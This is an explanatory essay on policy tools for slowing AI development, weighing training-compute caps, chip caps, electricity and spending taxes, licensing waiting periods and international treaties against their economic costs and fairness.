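A cap on training is the easiest to define. Training takes about six calculations for each of a model's internal numbers and each token of text, so a model with 50 billion of these numbers takes about 10^25 calculations to train on 36 trillion tokens. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it and report serious incidents. If the EU turned this threshold into a cap, better methods would gradually weaken it. For example, if they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years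 a developer could do with 10^25 calculations what used to take nine times as many. The cap also wouldn't stop anyone from building data centers to run models, so it would do little to limit the use of land or electricity.

A cap on total computing would limit resources directly. It could be practical, because inspectors could count chips at TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory much more easily than they could search every data center. Even a cap that allowed growth could make a large difference. If yearly sales of computing power grew 1.5-fold a year, they would rise less than eightfold in five years, compared with almost 100-fold at the recent rate. But Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to enforce the cap together, against the interests of some of their most valuable companies, and China would have even more reason to build its own factories.

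A tax on electricity would have to be large to stop companies from building data centers. The 1-gigawatt data center in the earlier example has to earn $9.2 billion a year beyond its running costs. A tax of $100 per megawatt-hour, which is more than the electricity itself costs, would add about $880 million a year, or less than 10% of that amount, so many owners would pay it and build anyway.

A large enough tax on spending could end a race. In the two-company example where a lead takes 80 of the market, a company gains 30 by spending an extra 20. If the government taxed spending at just over 50%, the extra 20 would cost more than 30, so neither company would spend it. Each would then earn about 35 after tax, compared with 20 in the race. So the companies should want this tax, as long as it applies to both. If one of them is abroad and doesn't pay the tax, it spends a lot and takes the market.

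Licensing gives a government the most control over which models companies build, but officials have to judge whether a model is dangerous, and many of the people who know enough to do so work for the companies. Licensing would limit resource accumulation only indirectly, by delaying the models that justify the next data center. If Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days per generation applied to everyone, it could add up to between eight months and a year over four generations of much stronger models, provided that companies couldn't use the time to get ahead on something else.

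Only an international agreement could deal with both companies that move abroad and governments that fear each other. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web. Rivals have limited expensive equipment before. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the tonnage of their battleships, which, like large data centers, took years to build and were hard to hide. The cap held for more than a decade, but the navies built more cruisers because the treaty didn't limit their number, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. A treaty on computing power would leave a similar gap if developers could make up for missing chips with better software, which inspectors can't see in satellite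 images.

### What limits would cost

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that a company wants rules because they will hurt its competitors more. The accusation has some force. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could pay for them with about six hours' revenue, while a startup might have to spend everything it had raised. The waiting period, however, falls hardest on whichever company has the strongest model and gives the others up to three months to catch up. A law could also exempt small developers, as the European threshold in effect does. A cap on total computing would be harder to make fair. If each company could keep only the chips it already had, the cap would protect the hyperscalers from new rivals for as long as it lasted. Governments could auction the permits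 instead, but the hyperscalers could afford to bid the most.

Limits would also delay any benefits from AI. In Korinek's fastest scenario the economy grows 18% a year, so a one-year delay would leave output about 15% lower in each later year than without the delay. Some people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure in time. Someone who thinks a year's delay would greatly reduce the chance of permanent disempowerment could reasonably accept these losses. They are much harder to justify if the companies build the same data centers in another country.
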